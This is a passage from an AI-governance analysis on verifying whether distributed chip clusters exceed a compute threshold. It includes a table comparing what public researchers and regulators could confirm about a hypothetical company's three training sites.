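The reply is convincing that officials can find the chips when the threshold is near 10²⁰, because few companies buy enough to reach it. It is less convincing for the very small clusters in the MIRI draft, which a university or a wealthy individual could afford. It also doesn't settle whether the chips at several known sites work together. Purchase records and power bills can show that X has 60,000 chips in one place and access to 80,000 more elsewhere, but not that all of them are training one model.

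### What an outsider could confirm about the three sites

The table compares what a researcher without legal powers could learn about X's project today, if X had announced nothing, with what a regulator could learn by demanding records.

| Fact | Researcher using public sources | Regulator with access to records |
|---|---|---|
| The sites exist | Perhaps, but each is below 100 megawatts | Yes, from permits and utility accounts |
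| A and B are 8 km apart | Yes, after finding both | Yes |
| A has 60,000 H100s | Only a rough range | Yes, from invoices and an inspection |
| X owns half of the venture at B | Perhaps, from company filings | Yes, from the shareholder agreement |
| X leases Site C from Z | Only if someone discloses the lease | Yes, from Z |
| A 10-terabit link joins A and B | Perhaps the cable's route, but not its speed | Yes, from the fibre contract and equipment |
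| All three sites are training one model | No | Probably, from X's logs and staff |

After finding Sites A and B, the researcher could confidently apply a distance rule to them, but could not tell whether their combined capacity exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second. The regulator could establish the capacity, ownership and cable speed with documents from companies other than X, but would rely mostly on X for evidence of the shared training run. Z could confirm that Site C's chips were busy and exchanging data with Site B, but only X would have the complete training logs.
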